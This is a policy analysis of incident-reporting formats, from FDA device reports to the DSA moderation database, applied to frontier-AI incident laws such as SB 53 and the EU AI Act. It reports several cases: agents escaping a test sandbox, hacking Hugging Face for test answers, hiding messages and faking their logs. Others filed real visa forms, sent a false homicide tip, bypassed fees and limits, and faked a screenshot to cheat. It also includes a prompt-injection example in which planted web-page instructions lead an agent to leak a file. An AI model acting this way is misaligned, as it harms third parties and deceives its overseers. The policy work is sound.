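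The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how it learns of them. It must report a crash once it has "notice", which can come from a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. A car that automatically sends crash data to its maker will therefore produce more reports than an equally dangerous car that doesn't. In NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. That share may partly reflect how its cars drove, how many of them used the feature, and how well Tesla's telemetry worked. The counts don't show how much each factor contributed, so a regulator who ranked companies by them would penalize good monitoring.

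Two companies may also report the same crash. The order encourages the second company to include the first report's ID in its narrative so that NHTSA can match them. But a company may keep the narrative confidential, so the public depends on NHTSA to match the reports. The agency warns that some totals in its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because multiple reports of the same crash can contain different values.

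The 2025 amendment mostly reduced what companies must file. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says that it "significantly eases some of the reporting obligations". It extended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, and companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline probably loses little evidence and may produce better first reports. The towing change does lose useful evidence, because a car that drives itself into a barrier without setting off an air bag or hurting anybody may have the same fault as one that later kills its driver.

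In 2026 NHTSA sought approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to keep collecting the reports for three more years, with modifications. Consumer Reports (2026) and the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), filed comments on 4 May.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish a statistic instead of reporting incidents. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

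The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The summary must give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two.

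A vendor usually sells the same tool to many employers, and the rules let an auditor pool their data. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Here are invented figures for two employers that use the same tool.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 240 of 400 (60%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 0.75 |
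| Law firm | 120 of 600 (20%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Both, pooled | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 318 of 1,000 (31.8%) | 0.88 |

The ratio is below 0.8 at both employers, but the pooled ratio is well above it. This effect, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the women applied to the call centre, which accepts a far larger share of its applicants, and that raises women's overall selection rate. If the same people applied, a tool that selected 36% of men and 31.8% of women at each employer would produce the same published summary, so anyone deciding whether to investigate the law firm couldn't tell the two cases apart from the summary. The two rows could also be two jobs at one company.

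For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The ratio is then 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio of the interview rates is 0.33. The rules presumably use the median because it works for every audit, whatever cut-off the employer has chosen.

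The best defence of the impact ratio in general is that it is simple and lets a candidate compare one tool with another. Pooling employers' data also has a statistical justification. If an employer has only ten female applicants, accepting one more of them raises their selection rate by ten percentage points, so that employer's own ratio would mean very little. The auditor could keep both advantages by publishing the pooled ratio along with the range across employers and job types, leaving out any with too few applicants.

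The larger loss was in audit summaries that were never published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit summaries and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found 18 summaries and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't show that most employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have one that it considers out of scope, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair or that employers with bad results had decided the law didn't cover their tools.

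The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called it "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one. So an official who looked harder could find part of the evidence, even if a missing summary proved nothing by itself.

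The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. Tougher enforcement should lead to more posted audits, but it won't add any rows of data to them. A small change to the format would help with employers that post no audit. Those above a certain size could file a one-line statement that they use no covered tool, with the reason. The city could check these statements, and it could punish a false one more easily than a missing web page.

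### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act went much further towards individual records. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must give the user a "statement of reasons". Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Earlier disclosures were mostly totals covering six months or more, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database "revolutionary" by comparison.

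A record shows what the platform did, whether it relied on the law or its own terms, the category of violation (chosen from a fixed list), the type of content, some dates, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. It does not include the post. The Act forbids platforms to put personal data in the database, and posts often contain it. Fixed fields are also practical, because nobody could read free text for every record. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day.

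*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) used these fields to examine 156 million statements from two months. It found that platforms detected and decided most violations by automated means and rarely gave misinformation as the reason. TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X.

Deciding what a regulator should do about that last number is much harder. TikTok may have enforced its rules more strictly, its users may have broken them more often, or X may have been failing to moderate. The two companies may also have counted differently, for instance if one filed a statement for each hidden comment and the other didn't. All of these explanations fit the same records, but they call for different responses, from an investigation of X to a clearer instruction on the form. To choose between them, a regulator would need the total number of posts and a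 sample of them, including some that the platforms left alone.

For the same reason, nobody can use the database to tell whether a decision was right. The records of a wrongly removed news photograph and a correctly removed propaganda image could match in every field.

The categories also caused problems. One of the most common reasons platforms gave in the early data was that content fell outside the "scope of platform service", a label that could cover almost anything a platform doesn't want to host. *Automated Transparency*, which studied 131 million statements from November 2023, concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to map the database's categories to the platforms' own terms and conditions. This mapping can help a reader see which rules a broad category might refer to, but it can't show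 which rule a particular post broke if the platform recorded only the category.

Some errors came to light because the platforms had to report similar facts twice, once to the database and again in periodic transparency reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* compared the two and found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst of the eight platforms. X had reported to the database that it made no automated decisions. Companies complain with some justice that duplicate reporting is a burden, but here it let outsiders check the data in a way that neither source allowed alone.

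In November 2024 the Commission adopted harmonised templates for the periodic reports, in Implementing Regulation 2024/2835. Platforms had to collect data in the new form from July 2025 and publish the first reports in early 2026, and the Commission changed the database's categories to match. Common templates should make it easier to compare platforms and to spot contradictions between a platform's two sets of figures. They don't add any posts to the database, so a researcher who needs the posts has to use another part of the Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

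### Which losses carry over to general-purpose AI

Sorted by the kinds of loss in the previous section, the four formats overlap less than one might expect.

| Format | What it lost | Where the evidence remained |
|---|---|---|
| FDA spreadsheets | Written accounts (missing field); single events, where one filing stood for many (aggregation) | With the makers, if they had kept it; the FDA held the individual rows |
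| NHTSA crash order | System version and narrative (withheld from the public only); mileage (missing field) | With NHTSA for the withheld items; with the companies for mileage |
| Local Law 144 | Differences between employers and jobs (averaging); the reason for a missing audit | With auditors, vendors and employers |
| Digital Services Act database | The post itself (missing field); the exact rule it broke (coarse category) | With the platforms, while they kept the post |

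In most of these cases somebody still had the evidence, so it could in principle be recovered. The public took about two decades to recover the FDA's evidence, which suggests that keeping evidence is of little use to the public if nobody outside the agency knows to request it.

Regulators of the most capable AI models do not yet have the FDA's volume problem. Device makers filed about 480,000 summary reports in 2017, whereas the publicly known break-outs from AI tests in 2026 are few enough to investigate one at a time. A frontier AI law that accepted critical safety incidents in batches would therefore lose a lot of evidence and save regulators very little reading. The argument for batches will be stronger under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will cover many more companies. Even there, regulators should be careful about which events they treat as "well-known". A surgical stapler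 can stay on the market for years with the same design, but developers replace AI models every few months, and a failure seen in earlier models may have a different cause in a new one.

SB 53's incident report doesn't include hours of use, which is almost the same gap as the missing mileage in NHTSA's reports. Three break-outs in a thousand hours of agent testing are more worrying than three in a million hours. Usage is harder to define for AI than for cars, because an agent may send one message or work for a week. But a developer could at least report the number of runs of the same kind and how many of them it had monitored. The number monitored matters because a company that watches its agents closely will find more to report, as Tesla did with its telemetry.

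Withholding the narrative would do more damage in AI incident reports than it does in car crash reports, because the company may hold the only record when an agent misbehaves inside its own systems. A car crash usually leaves a police report, a damaged vehicle and perhaps a witness, and NHTSA points to this other evidence when it refuses to keep most of the form secret.

The impact ratio has limited use for general-purpose models, since most of what they do isn't selection from a pool of applicants, though it remains relevant when an employer uses one to sort CVs. The arithmetic behind the pooling problem applies far more widely, because a model's average over many tasks or languages can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Null compliance is also a problem for incident reporting. If California receives no incident report from a developer in a given year, the developer may have had no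 incidents, missed them, or decided that they fell outside the definition.

The moderation database is probably the weakest comparison for rare and dissimilar incidents, which don't fit well into a fixed list of categories. It is a closer match for the large numbers of requests AI companies refuse and accounts they ban for misuse. If a legislature ever requires public records of those decisions, the companies will have the same privacy reason to leave out the conversations, and researchers will again be unable to tell a justified ban from a mistake unless some of them can see a sample of those conversations.

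## Deciding which events must be reported

The definition of a reportable event is the first point where a regulator can lose evidence. If a law covers only injuries, a developer whose agents escape their test environment thirty times without injuring anyone files nothing, just like a developer whose agents never escape.

### What counts as an incident in the EU and the US

Under the EU's AI Act, an event is a serious incident if an AI system's failure "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). California, New York and Illinois instead list four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA reproduces the wording from California's SB 53).

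| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU | Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | There must be a breach, but not necessarily an injury |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| States | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them | Yes: death or bodily injury |
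| States | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about | Yes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| States | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| States | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit such deception |

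The EU's threshold for property damage is much lower than California's $1 billion. If an agent wiped a company's records and cost it €20 million, that might well count as serious harm to property in the EU. The EU's wording is also vaguer. DLA Piper notes that many terms are undefined or loosely described, and that industry has complained about this. It isn't clear, for example, whether a power cut that engineers fix within a day is "irreversible". The European Commission (2025) left general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on serious incidents, so the guidance won't settle such questions for those models.

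Under the states' wording, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that anyone with enough hardware needs to run it), the developer would have to report the theft only if somebody was hurt.

California's bill was once broader. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes legislators had made to answer the bill's opponents. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". These were presumably theft of weights and loss of control, the two categories that now require death or bodily injury. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. New York and Illinois later adopted the same definition, so California's compromise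 now sets the threshold in all three states.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

These definitions faced their first serious test within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped and, between 9 and 13 July, carried out 17,600 hacking actions and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Nobody was injured, and the known financial damage was limited.

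California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing describes the law as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. The paper leaves out deception, the only category the break-in could have fit.

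Arnold and Llerena checked each element of that category and found the answer unclear. When they wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The last element was the hardest to meet, because it concerns a catastrophe with more than fifty casualties and the break-in caused no injuries.

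The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That sounds much more like deceiving the developer, though the state's reading is still defensible on the last element alone. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the faked logs when Snow spoke. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company that hasn't yet found the deception can reasonably argue that the 15 days haven't begun. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, because the developer must establish the facts that a report is supposed to bring out.

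In Europe, OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and Bastians and Herbosch think it had to. Others disagree, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

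TNW raised the separate problem that Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The other model was public, so whether the Act required a report might depend on what each model did. The Code of Practice also covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't name, so a signatory such as OpenAI could report the break-in under the Code without conceding that the Act required it.

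OpenAI's filings on other incidents don't make the threshold clearer. It filed a report on the German wiki where its agents had exchanged messages, although Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the episode fell below the EU's threshold. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. An official who had only the formal filings might conclude that the wiki incident was more serious, and could easily be wrong.

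### Visa applications and other voluntary disclosures

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed events that probably met none of these definitions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their own web tool.

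Anthropic's AI agents filed real US visa applications after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agents filed 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. The government had processed none of them when the error came to light. In another test, a model sent Philadelphia authorities a made-up report of a homicide.

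Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal, notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. Nobody was hurt, and filling in a real form by mistake is not the same as deceiving the developer. But if Cross is right about the cause, other companies would want to know, since any of them might run a test in which the practice site fails while the real one is reachable. The false homicide report might also have sent police to someone's home.

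Voluntary disclosure brought these events to light, which is some evidence that the law need not do everything. OpenAI now has a standing process for such disclosure. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior", a criterion based on what the model did rather than on the damage. The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company decides what to include. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but a regulator could have received the full version in confidence.

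### Near misses

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* addresses near misses in the first of its seven recommendations. It says the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

The main argument for including near misses is that luck often decides whether an event does harm. An agent that escapes from a test may reach a hospital's network or an abandoned wiki, and a regulator can learn little about the developer's precautions from which one it reaches. If one escape in a hundred injures somebody, a regulator that hears only about injuries would receive its first report, on average, after the hundredth escape, and would miss 99 earlier chances to ask what was wrong. *Designing Incident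 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents for similar reasons, and lists uses for the information that don't depend on harm, such as finding new risks and checking whether safeguards work.

One argument against requiring companies to report near misses is that they are hard to define. A company usually knows whether somebody has died, but almost anything an agent does "could have" caused harm in some circumstances. Another is that there could be too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, an agency could receive thousands of reports and overlook the next incident like the one involving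 Hugging Face.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change a regulator's view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and safety or security failures. That is the right aim, but "unexpected" leaves a lot to a company's judgement. An engineer could more easily apply a factual trigger, such as an agent acting on an outside system in a way that neither the developer nor the system's owner had authorised.

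| Event | State definition | EU definition | Unauthorised action on an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Officials: no; lawyers: unclear | Disputed | Yes |
| Messages on the German wiki | No | Doubtful, though OpenAI filed a report | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Link shorteners used to avoid a tool's limits | No | No | Probably not, if the services allow anyone to use them |
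| Faked screenshot of a web app | No | No | No |

This trigger would cover the first three events and exclude most ordinary cheating. It would miss anything that happens entirely inside the developer's own systems, such as an agent falsifying its logs, so a law would still need a category for deception. It would also miss a human copying a model's weights to steal them. Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt, which would reverse much of the 2025 amendment.

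### Testing and internal use

GovAI's second recommendation is to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, so a law that applies only after release misses incidents from the period when outsiders know least. SB 53 already covers some of these incidents. Reports under the law must state whether an incident involved internal use, and the law's exception for tests applies only to deception that the test was designed to elicit.

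Tests could reasonably be exempted from reporting. Developers run them to make models misbehave under controlled conditions, and a company that tests harder will find more misbehavior. If every finding had to be reported, the easiest way to stay out of trouble would be to test less. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in tying the reporting duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because companies could then skip the assessments or do them badly.

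The Commission official's position could limit this problem because it exempts misbehaviour only if it stays inside the test. However, misbehaviour that gets out must also affect the EU market before it has to be reported. The visa applications went to an American agency, so the AI Office might have no right to a report on them, even if a European developer was about to make the same mistake. A designer who adopts this position could drop the market condition for developers whose models are already on sale in the EU, or ask for such events to be included in periodic summaries.

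### One event or many

Twenty visa applications could be counted as one incident, two or twenty. The choice affects the totals a regulator publishes and can determine whether an event must be reported at all. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the casualties or damage "arising from a single incident". Suppose a flaw in one model causes agents at 10,000 companies to destroy data worth $200,000 each. The total damage is $2 billion, but if each company's loss counts as a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold.

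Counting every action as a separate incident would be no better. The Hugging Face break-in would become 17,600 incidents, and a company with detailed logs would appear far more dangerous than one with poor logs. Grouping all similar events into one incident undercounts them, as in the FDA's pelvic-mesh reports.

Reports are probably most useful when each one covers a single cause. A developer would file one report for each distinct failure, judge its severity by the total harm, and list the date and effect of every occurrence. It would have to file a new report if the failure recurred after a claimed fix, because a failed fix calls for a different response from a known fault. The developer may not know on the first day whether two events share a cause. It could file them separately and link them later, which is easier than separating events already merged into one report.

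### Burden and legal exposure

How many events a law should cover depends on how much work each report takes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a company must provide a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That is reasonable after a death but excessive for a batch of unprocessed visa forms. California requires very little. Arnold and Llerena argue that light reporting duties can cover a wide range of events, while heavier duties should apply only to the most serious events. On that principle, California could widen its definition without adding much work, but the EU would first need a shorter notice for near misses.

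Legal exposure is harder to deal with. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation and a legal non-profit sued under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. After seeing this, a company may prefer to describe its next break-out as an ordinary test result. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but someone could still sue over the facts in it. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.

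Voluntary disclosure already creates much of this exposure, but only for the companies that are most open. A duty to report near misses would at least cover competitors that disclose less. That seems a good enough reason to accept some unnecessary reports from frontier developers, since there are few of them. The argument is weaker for the EU's high-risk systems, where thousands of smaller companies might have to learn the rule and most would never have anything important to report.

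### Who can change the definition

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. By late August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

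Each year, the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Legislature would have to amend the law to change. So the governor's office was only partly right about the reporting rules when it replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Arnold and Llerena would rather give an agency narrow powers to adjust the list of reportable incidents, so that it could add new kinds of failure and remove those that everyone already understands.

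The federal government might adopt a wider reporting trigger first. Cross reports that a White House task force, which President Trump created on 4 October, responded to the visa applications by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called this disclosure "not optional". The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. If the demand led to formal guidance, SB 53 would let the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with that guidance in place of its own rules, as long as the federal standard was at least substantially equivalent. That standard would not have to require reports to California, so the state could end up with a broader definition of an incident but receive no reports under it.

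## Designing the incident form

Once a company accepts that an event is reportable, the form determines how much it must explain. Three official forms are developed enough to compare. The EU has a draft template for high-risk systems and a published one for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 lists the items that the state's reporting portal must collect.

### What the three official forms ask for

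The EU's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, seems to be adapted from a form for medical devices. It has fields for a catalogue number, a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, and in one place it uses "manufacturer" instead of the AI Act's term, "provider". Contact details take up 47 boxes, though no company would need to fill in all of them. The form has a single box for what went wrong, its effects and its probable cause.

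The European Commission's draft guidance limits Article 73 reports from makers of medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, so these makers will rarely use this form, even though a lot number could help an authority trace a faulty batch of surgical robots. For software that sorts CVs, most of the product numbers will stay blank, apart from the software version. The "Model" field sits next to the catalogue number and seems to mean the model of the product. The form has no field for the general-purpose model the system runs on. If three vendors' CV-sorting tools failed in the same way because they ran on the same model, an authority would learn this only if the vendors volunteered it. The form also has no field for logs or for prompts, the instructions that people or software give to a model.

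The question about harm asks how many users the incident affected, which Sidhu and colleagues consider narrow. It can miss people who are harmed by a system but don't use it. If a company's CV-sorting tool wrongly rejected 5,000 applicants, the company could truthfully enter just the number of recruiters who ran it, because the applicants aren't users.

The draft is much better on timing. It has separate fields for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company realised it had to report it, so an official can see how long each step took. The company must also mark whether the report is initial, follow-up or final, and say when the next one will arrive. A final report includes a box for root causes and a question about whether the company has reviewed its risk assessment.

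California's list has only four items. The portal must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The reasons should show whether the company is reporting stolen weights or a model that deceived its developer, but the list doesn't require the developer to name the model. On Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the state calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but four items, one of them free text, don't standardise reports much. The statute sets a minimum, so Cal OES could probably add fields, but it is less clear that a developer would have to fill them in.

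The EU's template for general-purpose models covers causes in the most detail. Its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists nine items, seven of which belong in the first report: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, a description of the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related pattern in the company's monitoring data (such as a run of near misses), can come later. The root cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

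| Evidence | EU draft, high-risk systems | California SB 53 | EU template, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end, detection, awareness that it was reportable | Date of incident | Start and end, or best approximations |
| Product or model | Product numbers and software version; not the underlying model | Not on the list | Model involved |
| Course of events | One box, shared with effects and likely cause | Short and plain statement | Chain of events |
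| Cause | Separate box in final report | Not on the list | Root cause analysis |
| Inputs and outputs | No field | Not on the list | Both, within the root cause analysis |
| Logs and other evidence | No field | Not on the list | Description of what exists |
| Near misses | No field | Not on the list | Related patterns |
| Internal use | No field | Yes or no | No separate item |

### The insurer's leak on each form

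The leak from the earlier test, in which an insurer's agent emails a customer's file to an outsider, shows how much these differences matter. The table assumes that the insurer built the agent on another company's model and that every law covers the leak, though California's almost certainly wouldn't. The cause is either instructions an attacker planted on a web page or a permission an administrator set wrongly. The table gives the shortest truthful account a company could file once it knows the cause.

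| Form | If the cause was planted instructions | If the cause was a faulty permission | Can the regulator tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "An agent emailed a confidential file to an outside address." | The same | No |
| EU draft, high-risk systems | "The agent could email attachments outside the company without approval." | The same | Not necessarily |
| EU template, general-purpose models | "Input: a web page telling the agent to send the file." | "Input: an employee's routine request." | Yes, in the final report |

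The answer in the middle row is honest, because the draft form calls for "possible root causes" or "causative factors", and the lack of an approval step is a causative factor in both cases. It explains why the email wasn't stopped but leaves out what led the agent to send it. Many companies would write more, and an authority could send the form back. The general-purpose template separates the causes because it calls for the inputs, and the Commission could add the same question to the high-risk form while that is still a draft.

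The insurer would complete the high-risk form, but the model's developer would complete the other two. The form with the best questions can therefore go to a company that lacks some of the information needed to answer them. The developer may have the text its model read, but it can't see the insurer's permission settings. It might report a routine request and a normal output, and never learn that the file should have been inaccessible. The Code partly addresses this, since signatories agree to make it easier for the businesses and people who use their models to report incidents to them.

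### Twelve other reporting forms

Designers can also look at forms that outsiders, such as security researchers, already use to report problems with AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 forms and proposed frameworks. Some belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others to security agencies and public incident databases. Most of the reports they receive are voluntary.

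The number of fields ranged from 7, on the form for reporting software bugs to OpenAI, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. Longer forms didn't always collect more. Longpre and colleagues also counted the kinds of information on each form, such as severity, location and steps to reproduce the problem. The 53 fields at MITRE ATLAS covered 19 kinds, while 29 fields in a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered 21. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content has about twice as many fields as its bug form but covers 8 kinds of information against 11. The researchers' own form, also called FLARE-AI, covers 22 with at most 30 fields. (They also drew up the list of kinds, so it would be surprising if their form had done badly.)

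Most of the 12 collected only the model's name or left further detail to free text. Developers told the researchers that this isn't enough to fix a problem. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A fault may exist in only one of these combinations. Developers therefore want to know the model, the version, how the person reached it, and the location, which affects which laws apply.

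The person reporting often can't supply the model version, because the developer of a hosted model can change it without users noticing. An insurer that rents its model would be in much the same position. Some developers suggested recording the identifier of the session in which the problem occurred, so that the model's developer can look up the version and the logs. A session identifier would be a more useful addition to the EU's high-risk form than a lot number, at least for software.

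Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities, incident databases and security coordinators. People who file reports wanted few questions, while those who receive them wanted many. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields and shows most others only if earlier answers make them relevant. For instance, questions about an attacker appear only if the reporter has said someone could exploit the flaw.

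The consultation included trial runs in which security researchers reported flaws they had actually found. It didn't measure whether a shorter form brings in more reports, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. Their evidence also comes from outside researchers, who can abandon a tedious form and usually can't see the system's configuration or training data. A developer with a legal duty to report has to finish the form and can look most things up, so a regulator can reasonably ask a frontier developer for more than the six required fields that may be right for a volunteer.

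### The OECD, CSET and Sidhu templates

Three proposals show what a fuller official form might contain. In 2025, the OECD published its framework of 29 criteria, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed components for a mandatory system. Sidhu and colleagues compare both with the Commission's approach and add their own template.

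The OECD's criteria focus most on how people were using the system. They cover its autonomy, whether several AI systems interacted, and which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses. The reporter says whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose among categories of cause such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The insurer would presumably report the wrong permission as human error. Planted instructions are harder to classify because the attacker never used the agent in the ordinary sense, but "intentional misuse" is probably close enough for an official to tell the two incidents apart.

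CSET asks for more technical documentation, including model cards, system cards and datasheets. These would help an official find out what a model's developer had promised or tested. They wouldn't help with the insurer's leak, because the model card would be the same whether a web page or a setting caused it. Explaining the leak requires a few lines about what the system did that day. CSET's questions about harm are more useful here, because they cover whether the harm can be put right and how often it occurs.

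Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the model's version as well as its name, and a reporter can repeat that part of the form for each system involved. It also counts affected people who weren't users. One field asks what the system did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and another asks for suspected causes, whereas the Commission's draft puts both in the same box. If the insurer first blames its permission settings and later finds the web page, it has to correct only the suspected cause. However, the template's list of intended uses, which ranges from facial recognition to content generation, has no entry for agents, so a company whose coding agent wiped a database would have to tick "other".

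Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to disagreement over whether a report should explain an incident or only flag it for investigation. Flagging may be enough for the European Commission, which can later demand more information from developers of general-purpose models. California's form is the least demanding of all, even though SB 53's section on incident reports doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand more information.

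### Free text or categories

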